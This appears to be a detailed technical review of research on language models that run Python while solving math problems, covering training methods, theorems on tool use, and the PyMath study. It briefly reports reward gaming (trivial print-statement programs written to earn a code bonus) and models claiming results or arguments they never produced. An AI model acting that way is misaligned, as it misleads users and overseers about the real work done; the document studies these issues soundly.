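Reinforcement learning in text alone reached 22.1%, so access to Python made hardly any difference without the filter. The fourth row is the most informative, because its method detects the same bad attempts as SimpleTIR but scores about half as much. Xue and colleagues think that penalizing these attempts also penalizes their sensible early turns, which teaches the model to stop after one program.

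With a 32B base model, SimpleTIR scored 59.9% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on AIME 2025. ReTool scored 67.0% and 49.3%, so a cold start may still help, although the two systems started from different models and were trained on different problems.

### How many programs the models run

ToRA averaged 1.02 rounds per problem, and reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily increase that number. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) reports that base models did better when allowed more interaction with the interpreter, but most of their successful solutions with code still ran only one program. For ToRL, raising the limit from one program to two added about two points on average and made each step a fifth slower. SimpleTIR's MATH-500 score improved with a higher turn limit, but its AIME 2024 score did not clearly improve.

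Models that already reason at length tend not to use code while thinking, and a prompt asking for it affects only the answer they write afterward. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, DART, to change this. DART arranges rollouts, or sampled attempts, in a tree whose branches share their opening text.

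DART begins with two ordinary attempts. It then searches the first four-fifths of the text for points just after a clause where the model is very uncertain about the next token. At one of these points, it inserts a hint that ends by opening a code block. The model continues from there twice, each time writing a program, reading its output and finishing the solution. Three such forks bring the total to eight attempts.

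The value r of any part of the tree is the share of correct endings that lead from it. The advantage of part s is

$$A(s) = \bigl[r(s) - r(\text{root})\bigr] + \bigl[r(s) - r(\text{parent})\bigr]$$

where the root is the problem itself and the parent is the part just before s. Suppose both ordinary attempts fail, and one fork from the first attempt leads to two correct solutions with code. Two of the four endings are right, so the root's value is 0.5. The shared opening of the first attempt leads to three endings, two of them right, which gives it a value of 0.67. Each continuation with code gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.67) = 0.83, and the failed text ending gets −1.17. The shared opening gets 0.33. GRPO would have penalized that opening as part of the failed attempt and rewarded it as part of the other two.

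After this training, the 4B reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking ran an average of 10.7 programs per problem on AIME 2024. It solved 73.5% of the problems, compared with 69.2% after text-only reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues kept the tree but gave each attempt a single advantage, the model solved 70.6% and ran 6.8 programs per problem. Choosing the forks at random lowered the score to 66.8%, below the text-only result.

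A high number of programs can be misleading. Li and colleagues also tested a method by Lin and Xu that adds a reward for calling code early, and found that it often produced trivial programs, such as a single print statement. Even so, with the larger Qwen3-8B, this method solved 61.1% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 57.6% for DART.

### When the code runs

ToRA usually wrote a short plan, ran its program and then finished. Reasoning models often work through the calculation in text first and use code only to check it. During ReTool's reinforcement learning, the model began writing code earlier in its responses. Its responses also shrank from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as programs replaced long written calculations.

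Li and colleagues designed a training method called CoRT to address two kinds of waste they found in DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The model put off using code until it had done the calculation in text, and after running code it often checked the result by hand. They inserted hints into the solutions to 30 older AIME problems wherever either habit appeared. One hint suggests using Python because the calculation looks tedious, and another tells the model not to doubt Python's arithmetic. The hints still allow the model to check the program's logic.

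A model could not place the hints precisely enough, so people placed them by hand. Fine-tuning a 32B reasoning model on these 30 solutions cut its token use by about 30%, while its score on AIME 2024 went from 72.9% to 72.1%. The improvement in accuracy of about four points over five tests came after Li and colleagues used the model to generate 800 more solutions and filtered out the wrong and wasteful ones.

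They also report a saving of about 50% for a 1.5B model, but this can't be attributed to the 30 examples alone, because the small model first learned from the improved 32B model on 10,000 examples and then went through reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 41.0%.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes when the model's code runs. Most systems run each block as soon as it is complete, even if it only defines a function and prints nothing. The empty output can interrupt the model's reasoning, and the model may then make up a result. With the paper's method, IH-GRPO, the interpreter holds the code until the model writes a special execution token, then runs all the held blocks together.

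Delaying code execution lets the model define a function, continue reasoning in text, and write the rest of the program later. In 768 sampled responses, unexpected output interrupted 4.98% when code ran immediately and 0.68% when execution could be delayed.

IH-GRPO also treats running the code as a separate decision. One could first choose between running and continuing, and choose the next word only if the decision is to continue. The probabilities would be

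$$P(\text{run}) = 1 - \sigma(\theta_0), \qquad P(\text{word } i) = \sigma(\theta_0)\,\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_u e^{\theta_u}}$$

where σ turns the score θ₀ into a probability of continuing. An ordinary language model has no such first stage and picks the execution token from the same list as every other token. The two designs can start with identical probabilities and still change differently after an update. IH-GRPO adds a term to the loss that makes the ordinary model change approximately as the two-stage one would, without the cost of a second model.

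On six tests with Qwen3-8B, IH-GRPO averaged 66.3%. SimpleTIR averaged 62.0% when code ran immediately and 63.8% when it could wait, so waiting accounts for 1.8 points of IH-GRPO's 4.3-point gain and the new loss term for 2.5. But with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, waiting lowered DAPO's average from 44.8% to 41.6%.

### What happens after a crash

ToRA's training data contained no examples of recovering from a crash. In reinforcement learning, the model receives error messages during training and gets a reward if it goes on to reach the right answer.

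One of ReTool's examples is a problem about coins worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. The task is to count the amounts from 1 to 1000 cents for which the greedy method, which always takes the largest possible coin, uses the fewest coins. The model's first program called a function, `greedy`, that it had not defined, and Python returned an error. The model wrote that the functions had to be in the same piece of code, then rewrote the program with the definition included. For 42 cents, the new program gave nine coins for the greedy method and six for the best choice. The model's final answer, 610, was correct.

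Feng and colleagues call this ability emergent because they did not explicitly train the model for it. But the cold start used the kind of long solutions in which reasoning models often correct themselves, so the model may already have had the habit. A model trained with ToRL, which had no cold start, also repaired a program after a type error.

Penalizing code that fails to run has given mixed results. ToRL subtracted 0.5 from the reward for such code and saw no improvement. It suggests that the penalty may encourage programs too simple to be useful. CoRT subtracted only 0.1, and only when every program in an attempt failed. This raised the best AIME 2024 scores of two 1.5B models by about three and five points. A penalty of 0.5 made CoRT's results worse.

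Xue and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to label the reasoning patterns in correct solutions. Error correction appeared in 38.0% of SimpleTIR-32B's solutions and 25.8% of ReTool's. The researchers take this as evidence that a cold start narrows the range of strategies a model uses.

A model can also get stuck after its code crashes. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, counted the failed programs in Qwen3-8B's attempts at AIME 2024. Attempts with correct answers had a mean of 2.0 failed programs and a median of 1, while those with wrong answers had a mean of 14.6 and a median of 4. Hard problems probably cause both crashes and wrong answers, so these counts alone don't show that crashes lead to wrong answers.

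Their method, PruneTIR, tests this by removing the failures as the model works, with no further training:

- When the model fixes a crash, PruneTIR deletes the failed programs and error messages from the text and keeps the working version.
- If two more tries don't fix it, PruneTIR deletes them all and has the model start again from just before the first failure.
- If this happens twice in a row, PruneTIR tells the model to continue without code for a while.

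PruneTIR raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 62.1% to 72.7% and cut the average number of programs from 7.7 to 4.2. This is much better evidence that failed programs lower accuracy, although some of the gain may come from the fresh starts. PruneTIR also raised ReTool-32B's score from 67.0% to 69.7% on AIME 2024 and from 49.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2025. So even after reinforcement learning, ReTool was failing some problems because of errors it couldn't recover from.

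### One model with several starting scores

Four of the 2026 papers include Qwen3-8B, but their results on AIME 2024 are hard to compare because the model starts from a different score in each.

| Method | Starting score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| IH-GRPO | 34.7 | 61.7 |
| ReTool, repeated by Payoungkhamdee and colleagues | 43.8 | 67.5 |
| PruneTIR | 62.1 | 72.7 |
| DART | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| ReTool, repeated by DART's developers | 64.2 | 25.4 |

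IH-GRPO's gain of 27 points and DART's gain of less than 5 don't show which method improves a model more, because the starting scores were measured under different conditions. IH-GRPO tested the model with its long thinking mode off and responses limited to about 8,000 tokens. DART's starting score comes from long reasoning in text, and PruneTIR's comes from a model that already had Python.

The results of the two attempts to repeat ReTool differ by 42 points. DART's developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on ReTool's published demonstrations and tested it with short reasoning, which probably explains much of its low score. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues followed ReTool's two stages, but used GRPO instead of PPO, and got a large improvement.

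In both repeats, the cold start alone lowered the AIME 2024 score, from 43.8% to 40.8% in one and from 64.2% to 22.8% in the other. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also tried adding more checking, backtracking and planning to the demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, these additions raised the score of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 32.5% to 40.0% but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 67.5% to 58.8%. Demonstrations seem to help models that have not yet learned to reason at length, but can harm models that have.

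## Lin and Xu's argument that tools extend what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning raised the scores of models that use Python, but the models may have learned to solve new problems or only become more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) argue that tools make new problems solvable. Their August paper, from Tencent and Tsinghua University, contains two theorems, experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, and a training method that encourages earlier use of code. They say it gives the first formal proof that tool-integrated reasoning expands what a model can do.

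### What text-only training can reach

The argument starts from a finding about reinforcement learning without tools. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

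When the base models solved a problem only after many attempts, it was mostly not luck. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that training on text mostly makes the base model more likely to produce some of the solutions it could already produce. They suggest that interaction with an environment over several turns might overcome this limit.

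Lin and Xu state the limit in terms of support. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model writes trajectory y when given problem x. The model's support is the set of trajectories with a probability above zero:

$$\text{supp}(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

Its empirical support contains only the trajectories with a probability of at least some threshold ε:

$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

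If ε is 0.001, a solution that the model writes once in 100 attempts is in both the support and the empirical support, while one that it writes once in a million attempts is only in the support.

Lin and Xu took these definitions from *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), along with a theorem that reinforcement learning on text can't add anything to a model's support. The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its support already includes every finite text. Training could raise a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in ten without changing the support.

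Wu and colleagues make this point in a later version of their paper, whose subtitle changed from "may not escape" to "may or may not escape". That version relies on counts of solved questions instead. On about 3,400 questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given long reinforcement learning solved 48 that its starting model had never solved in many attempts, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. The leash is thus an observed tendency of current training methods to keep a model within what its starting model could solve, with a few exceptions.

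### The first theorem

Lin and Xu state in their first theorem that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a model with a tool contains all of a text-only model's empirical support and at least one more element.

To find something more, they use a random function H, an idealized black box from cryptography. For each new input, H returns m random bits, and it returns the same bits whenever it gets the same input again. The problem is to give H(x). A model with access to H can call it and copy the output. A model without access has to guess, and a guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y* is a trajectory that calls H and continues from its output, and the same language model is used in both systems, then

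$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{TIR}}(y^* \mid x) \times 2^{-m}$$

If m = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible outputs. If the model with the tool produces y* half the time, the text-only model produces it with probability 0.5/1,048,576, or about 0.0000005. With ε at 0.001, the trajectory is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but far outside that of the text-only model. Even a text-only model that guessed on every attempt would need about 727,000 attempts for an even chance of one correct guess. Reasoning wouldn't help, because the bits follow no rule.

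### What the proof leaves out

This part of the proof works, but the theorem also requires the model with the tool to keep every solution the text-only model had. Lin and Xu argue that it can write any text solution by never calling the tool. That shows the solution has a probability above zero, which puts it in the support, but the theorem is about empirical support, where the probability must be at least ε.

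The difference matters when a model puts much of its probability on code. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain short solution with probability 0.002, and ε is 0.001. Given a tool, the model starts with code 60% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The text solution's probability falls to 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0008, which is below ε. The model has gained some solutions but lost this one, so neither set of solutions contains the other.

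Lin and Xu have proved each half of the theorem for a different kind of support. Using plain support throughout doesn't help, because then the other half fails. A one-in-a-million guess still has a probability above zero, so y* is in the text-only model's support too.

Even in terms of plain support, a text-only model can produce some trajectories that a model with an interpreter can't. For example, it can write a program that adds 2 and 2 and then make up an output of 5, whereas an interpreter would return 4.

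There are at least two ways to repair the theorem. One is to require the same model and prompt in both systems. A solution without code then has the same probability in both. A trajectory with code and correct outputs is at least as probable with the tool, because the interpreter supplies the outputs with certainty. The inclusion therefore holds for every trajectory that contains no false outputs. But the text-only model in this comparison writes programs and predicts their outputs, which the MathCoder experiment showed is a poor way to work without an interpreter. The repair also doesn't apply to two models with different training, such as those in Lin and Xu's experiments.

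The other repair is to toss a coin before each attempt and use the text-only model if it lands heads. Every text solution then keeps at least half of its original probability, so it stays in the empirical support if we also halve ε. The combined system might need about twice as many attempts to find a solution that only the text-only model was likely to write.

The theorem's measure, the probability of a single solution, could also be improved. If every token in a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model could solve a problem on every attempt, in different words each time, and still have no solution above a threshold of 0.001. In their later version, Wu and colleagues add up the probabilities of all correct solutions to a question and check whether the total exceeds ε. The random function still separates the two models on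 this measure, and the coin toss still preserves at least half of the text-only model's chance of success. With these changes the theorem seems to be right, though hardly surprising, because a system that can choose whether to use a tool can do nearly everything it could do without the tool, and sometimes more.

### Random functions and competition problems

A random function has very little in common with a competition problem, because the answer to a competition problem follows from its wording, while no amount of reasoning reveals H(x). A text-only model asked for two consecutive integers with a product of 7,832 can find 88 by solving a quadratic instead of guessing. The factor of 2⁻ᵐ describes a model with no information about the answer, but an AIME problem gives the solver all the information needed to determine the answer.

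Python couldn't compute a truly random function either, because such a function has no short program, so Lin and Xu simply give the tool access to H in their proof. They mention SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, as a practical equivalent. But SHA-256 is a published series of simple steps, so a text-only model has the information it needs and could in principle carry them out one by one, though this would take a great deal of text and the model would probably make a mistake somewhere.

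The theorem fits search engines and databases much better than it fits Python, since they contain facts that a model may be unable to work out. Lin and Xu extend their argument to these tools in an appendix. Their second argument is more relevant to Python.

### The cost of writing out a loop

A program can describe a long calculation in a few lines. To check every number from 1 to 10,000,000, a model can write a loop of a few dozen tokens for an interpreter to run, while a model that works only in text has to write out every check. Lin and Xu give similar comparisons for solving systems of equations, computing Fibonacci numbers and searching a graph. In each case, they argue, the program's length stays constant while the text grows with the size of the problem.

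Lin and Xu group all trajectories that use the same basic algorithm and call each group a strategy. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has a nonzero chance of carrying it out within that budget. The budget includes the prompt, everything the model writes, and the tool's inputs and outputs.

The second theorem is that the text-only model's feasible support is a strict subset of the other model's. As printed, it states that there is a problem size n_B for which this holds "for any token budget B". The order of those two conditions is wrong:

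$$\text{printed: } \exists n\;\forall B \qquad\qquad \text{proved: } \forall B\;\exists n$$

Suppose each check takes 20 tokens. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, the model can write out 819 checks, so a problem that requires 1,000 is too large. With twice the budget, the same problem fits. Every budget has some problem size that exceeds it, but a large enough budget can handle any given size. The proof chooses the size after the budget, and the subscript in n_B suggests the same order, so this is almost certainly a slip in the wording.

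Lin and Xu treat as constant some token counts that can grow with the size of the problem. Their example for systems of equations calls a library function on a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If the problem lists the matrix, the prompt alone contains a million numbers, and the prompt counts toward the token budget. The argument works only when a short rule generates the data, as in "all integers up to 10,000,000".

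The budget also doesn't count running time. A loop over a trillion cases is short to write but will exceed any normal time limit. Failed programs use up tokens too. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to 50 program calls per AIME problem, at least one attempt in twenty used all 50.

A larger limitation is that the theorem applies to individual strategies, and a problem usually has more than one. Counting the terminating decimals among n/1375 takes a thousand checks by brute force, but only a few lines for someone who notices that n must be a multiple of 11. Under a small enough budget, the theorem rules out the brute-force count but not the shorter solution. Proving that a problem is beyond a text-only model would require showing that every strategy for it is too long, and competition problems are written to have short solutions, since contestants in exams such as the AIME work on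 paper without calculators.

Even so, the second argument explains why an interpreter helps in practice. A model that has one can still try every case when it doesn't find the short solution.

### Pass@k with and without Python

Lin and Xu trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with Python and one with text alone. They used DAPO to train both on the same 10,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem and up to 16,384 tokens per response. They then measured pass@k on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Omni-MATH-512. Omni-MATH-512 draws on a larger olympiad collection and contains the 512 hardest problems that a rule-based grader could mark reliably.

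| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024, Python | AIME 2024, text | AIME 2025, Python | AIME 2025, text | Omni-MATH-512, Python | Omni-MATH-512, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| 16 | 90.2 | 83.1 | 91.2 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 55.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The Python model was ahead at every number of attempts, whereas the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments crossed. On AIME, the final gaps were only two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH-512 gives much better evidence because its final gap of 13.7 points equals 70 problems. The gap there was 15.4 points with one attempt, so allowing many more attempts hardly reduced it.

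But the text scores come from the original Qwen3-8B, not from the version that Lin and Xu trained on text, so the comparison changes both the tool and the training. With one attempt, text-only training would probably have raised the text score and narrowed the gap. With 256 attempts, it might have lowered the text score, if the pattern in Yue and colleagues' experiments held, so the original model may be the stronger baseline there. On the other hand, training with a limit of 16,384 tokens may have made the Python model more likely to finish within the limit, while the original model was sometimes cut off. A third curve for the text-trained model would have separated the effect of the tool from the effects of training.

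On Omni-MATH-512, the Python model solved about 79 problems that the text model never solved in 256 attempts, while the text model solved about nine that the Python model never did. Some of those nine are probably due to chance, but the first theorem rules out problems that only the text model can solve.

The abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, for *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* describes some problems as "fundamentally out of reach for pure-text models". The experiment can't show this. If a model fails 256 times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as

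$$1 - 0.05^{1/256} \approx 1.2\%$$

at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues use the same formula for up to 8,192 attempts, where the limit is about 0.04%. The limit also applies only to that particular model. The text version of Qwen3-8B solved 86.7% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, does better than that on AIME without tools.

### Problems that don't look like computation

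Lin and Xu tested whether Python had helped only on problems that amount to a long calculation. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, each Omni-MATH-512 problem and the idea behind its solution, and had it rate the problem's "algorithmic friendliness" from 1 to 5. A 5 means that a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly, a 3 means that an algorithm works after a significant mathematical insight, and a 1 means that computation can't solve it at all.

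The gap between the models was largest for problems rated 4 or higher. For problems rated 2.5 or lower, the Python model was still about nine points ahead at pass@256. Lin and Xu conclude that tools help even with problems that depend on abstract insight.

The result suggests that the model used Python for more than obvious calculations, but it doesn't show that Python helped with the insight. The rating depends on the solution that Gemini was given, and a problem with an abstract solution may also have a numerical one. Every problem in the set has a final answer that a program can grade, so a model can sometimes find the answer by experiment, without the proof that a human solver would write.

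The contrast is sharper in tasks outside mathematics. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of models on multi-step tasks in commercial products, measured how much code execution helped eleven models. It helped most with filtering, collecting complete data and adding things up, and less when the hard part was choosing the right threshold or order of steps.

#### How the model used code

Lin and Xu read the model's solutions and describe three patterns. In the first, the model uses mathematics to turn a problem into something a program can search. One problem concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, whose corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. Writing x for a/(a + b), the model derived the equation

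$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

and had a program test all 10,000 pairs for a solution. The program returned 940, which is correct.

Lin and Xu argue that strategies like this are far too long to carry out in text. That is true of the 10,000 tests, but the problem also has a short solution. A side as long as the radius spans 60° at the circle's centre. If b is almost zero, the m long sides together span about 60m degrees, and if a is almost zero, the n long sides span about 60n degrees. The total has to be 360°. When one of m and n is at most 5 and the other is at least 7, one of these extremes is below 360° and the other is above it, so the total equals 360° somewhere in between. This gives 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. Ruling out all other pairs takes only a little more work.

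The second pattern is exploration. In one problem, the model had to find the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic equations has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. It got √3 from a simple case, used Python to find the roots in a few others, and then turned to algebra. The answer is right, but the proof, which Lin and Xu describe as rigorous, is wrong. It assumes that a term containing a is positive, although a is −1/2 in the model's own simple case. It then concludes that |b|/|a| is at least √3 for every non-real root. But when p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 1.75 and s = 1.5, the first cubic has the roots −1 ± 0.71i, for which the ratio is only 0.71.

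In the third pattern, the model plans the whole solution and leaves the calculation to Python. For a triangle problem, it set up coordinates, reflected a line, intersected it with a circle and added three distances to get a perimeter of 192. This pattern is the closest to using Python as a calculator, and it probably protects most directly against arithmetic mistakes.

### Encouraging earlier code

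After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model usually did most of its reasoning in text and ran code late. Lin and Xu suspected that running code earlier would encourage more exploration. They first tried adding a small bonus to the reward for correct attempts that ran code early, but training became unstable.

This happens because GRPO-style methods subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are all correct, and the bonuses make their rewards 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.98. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.016, so the advantages are about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Dividing by such a small number turns small differences in bonus into large differences in advantage, and training penalizes two correct solutions just because their code came later.

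Their alternative, Advantage Shaping Policy Optimization (ASPO), leaves the reward alone and adjusts the advantage afterward. For a correct attempt with code, in slightly different notation from theirs, the new advantage is

$$A_i' = A_i + \text{clip}\left(\delta\,\frac{t_i - \bar t}{\bar L},\; -cA_i,\; cA_i\right)$$

Here tᵢ is the position of the first code in the attempt, t̄ is the average of that position, and L̄ is the average length of an attempt. Both averages cover the group's correct attempts that use code. The setting δ is negative, so earlier code increases the advantage, and c limits the size of the change.

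For example, δ is −2, c is 0.7, and a group's responses average 10,000 tokens, with code starting after 4,000 tokens on average. If an attempt has an advantage of 1 and its code starts after 1,000 tokens, its advantage rises to 1.6. If its code starts after 9,000, the formula would subtract 1, but the limit reduces this to 0.7, so the advantage falls to 0.3. A correct attempt therefore never gets a negative advantage for late code. If all attempts in a group are correct, their advantages are zero and ASPO changes nothing.

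Training stayed stable, and the model began to write code much earlier and more often. On AIME 2025, its first code appeared about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the last problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy stayed about the same, which counts against the idea that using code earlier and more often opens up better strategies.

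Lin and Xu checked many responses by hand and found no trivial code written just to earn the bonus.

### Later tests of the claim

Many papers have cited the argument without testing it. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) repeats in its survey of earlier work that tools can break the invisible leash.

Li and colleagues, who developed DART, compared models trained with Python against a model trained on text alone, a comparison missing from Lin and Xu's curves. They take the results to confirm that tools expand what a model can solve. But they report scores only up to pass@8, where a model can still gain a lot just by becoming more reliable.

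Xu and Wang's Countdown experiment has a similar strength and weakness. They trained one model with a calculator and one without, for the same number of steps. With one attempt per puzzle, the model with the calculator solved 56.6% and the other 50.6%. With 16 attempts, they solved 74.0% and 66.6%. The gap grew slightly, as one would expect if the tool made new puzzles solvable. But 16 attempts is a small number, and Countdown is almost entirely arithmetic, so it favors a calculator.

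Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied the related question of whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can do when it has the same tool before and after training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and limited the number of attempts and the searches per attempt. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With one attempt, the trained model scored 33.5% and the original scored 36.3%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original solved 77.

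This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for text, but the evidence is weak. The trained model and the original differed on six questions, of which the trained model solved five and the original solved one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues also found that training had mostly made the model favor search strategies it already used occasionally. They call this reweighting, the same process that Yue and colleagues see as the limit of text-only training. Without any tool, the original and trained models each solved 84 of 100 problems on MATH-500, so learning to search had not improved the model's mathematics in general.

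## The PyMath experiment on right answers with incomplete reasoning

A grader that checks only the final answer gives a model the same credit whether it derived the result or found it by trial. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka argue that Python makes solutions found by trial more common. They claim that a model with a code interpreter tends to narrow its reasoning to what a program can compute, so it runs a search and gets the right number without showing why it is right.

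PyMath is a set of problems built to measure this behavior, called tool-induced myopia. Using code for a calculation doesn't count as myopia if the solution also contains the necessary derivation.

### Finding a minimum without proving it

Their main example is Problem 6 in Art of Problem Solving's *2017 USAMO* (2022), a copy of the USA Mathematical Olympiad paper. Four nonnegative numbers a, b, c and d add up to 4, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of

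$$S = \frac{a}{b^3+4} + \frac{b}{c^3+4} + \frac{c}{d^3+4} + \frac{d}{a^3+4}$$

The model with Python first tried easy cases. If only one number is nonzero, S is 1, and if all four are equal, S is 0.8. A numerical check then gave 2/3. The model tried other patterns and random samples, found nothing lower, and concluded that the minimum was 2/3, which is correct.

Even a very crude search finds this value. The following program tries only the 35 ways to split 4 into whole numbers:

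```python
from fractions import Fraction as F
from itertools import product
def S(a, b, c, d):
    return F(a, b**3+4) + F(b, c**3+4) + F(c, d**3+4) + F(d, a**3+4)
print(min(S(*p) for p in product(range(5), repeat=4) if sum(p) == 4))
```

The program prints 2/3, which occurs at a = b = 2 and c = d = 0. But it tests only whole numbers, and the problem also allows fractions. If the numbers had to add up to 5, the same search would wrongly give 3/4 as the minimum, since a = 2.8, b = 2.2 and c = d = 0 give about 0.741. A finer search would catch that mistake but still wouldn't prove that no lower value exists.

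The proof is short. Since b³ + 4 − 3b² = (b + 1)(b − 2)², which is never negative here, b³ + 4 is at least 3b². It follows that

$$\frac{a}{b^3+4} = \frac{a}{4} - \frac{ab^3}{4(b^3+4)} \ge \frac{a}{4} - \frac{ab}{12}$$

Adding the four inequalities of this kind gives

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{12} \ge 1 - \frac{4}{12} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The last step works because a + c and b + d add to 4, so their product is at most 4. The search would have been a good start on this proof, since a minimum where every variable is 2 or 0 suggests trying an inequality that becomes an equality at b = 2.

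Fatahi Bayat and colleagues contrast the search with the same model's solution without Python, which they mark as properly reasoned. But the abridged version they print also has a gap. It finds the only symmetric critical point, where all four numbers are 1, and then moves on to the boundary without ruling out a lower value at an asymmetric point in the interior.

#### When a search is enough

A search is a proof if it covers every case. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Its script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests" there are no others.

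The solution lacked only an upper bound on the smallest number, n. The largest possible product is (n + 4)(n + 5), and the other two products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The second expression exceeds the first by (n − 6)(n + 3), which is positive when n > 6, so there are no solutions above n = 6. With this bound, checking n from 1 to 6 by computer would have completed the proof.

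o4-mini's solution to a chess problem is worse, because it refers to an argument that isn't there. A "lame king" moves like a king but can't stay in the same column, and the task is to find how many squares of a 7 × 7 board it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini derived a useless bound, then wrote that a "sharper" count gives 43 squares, without doing the count. The real reason is simple. Every move switches between odd and even columns, and the even columns have only 21 squares, so a path starting in column 1 visits at most 21 even-column squares and 22 odd-column ones. A zigzag down the board reaches all 43.

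### How the experiment worked

PyMath contains 1,679 competition problems, of which 1,448 come from Omni-MATH, the olympiad collection that Lin and Xu also used. GPT-5 selected problems for which Python would be helpful but not sufficient. Two of the researchers labeled 40 random problems, and both agreed with 76.2% of GPT-5's selections in that sample. So perhaps a quarter of PyMath's problems do not clearly meet that criterion, although the sample is small.

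The researchers set aside 1,000 problems for evaluation and kept the rest for training and development. Seven models attempted these problems with and without their built-in code interpreters. Running code was optional when the interpreter was available. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%, so some of GPT-5's "with Python" solutions didn't run any code.

There were four measures:

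- Final accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer.
- Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred one version's solution.
- Miss rate is the share of steps in the reference solution that GPT-5 couldn't find in the model's solution.
- The step score comes from a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to spot faulty steps.

The last three use only solutions with correct final answers. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the version without Python and the second is for the version with it.

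| Model | Accuracy | Win rate | Miss rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 58.6 / 41.4 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 93.0 / 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 54.4 / 45.6 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 88.6 / 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 49.0 / 50.9 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 56.0 / 44.0 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 57.5 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 65.0 / 68.5 |
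| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 54.6 / 45.4 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 81.5 / 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 41.3 / 58.6 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 77.9 / 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 / 43.3 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 46.2 / 48.8 | 76.7 / 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points while the other three measures got slightly worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that tools improve answers but make reasoning worse.

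### Where the gains and losses came from

The abstract contrasts an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 points with tool-free models winning "up to 41.5% more often", but these figures come from different models. Python raised o4-mini's accuracy by 19.3 points, and the judge slightly preferred the solutions o4-mini wrote with it. The 41.5% figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell with Python.

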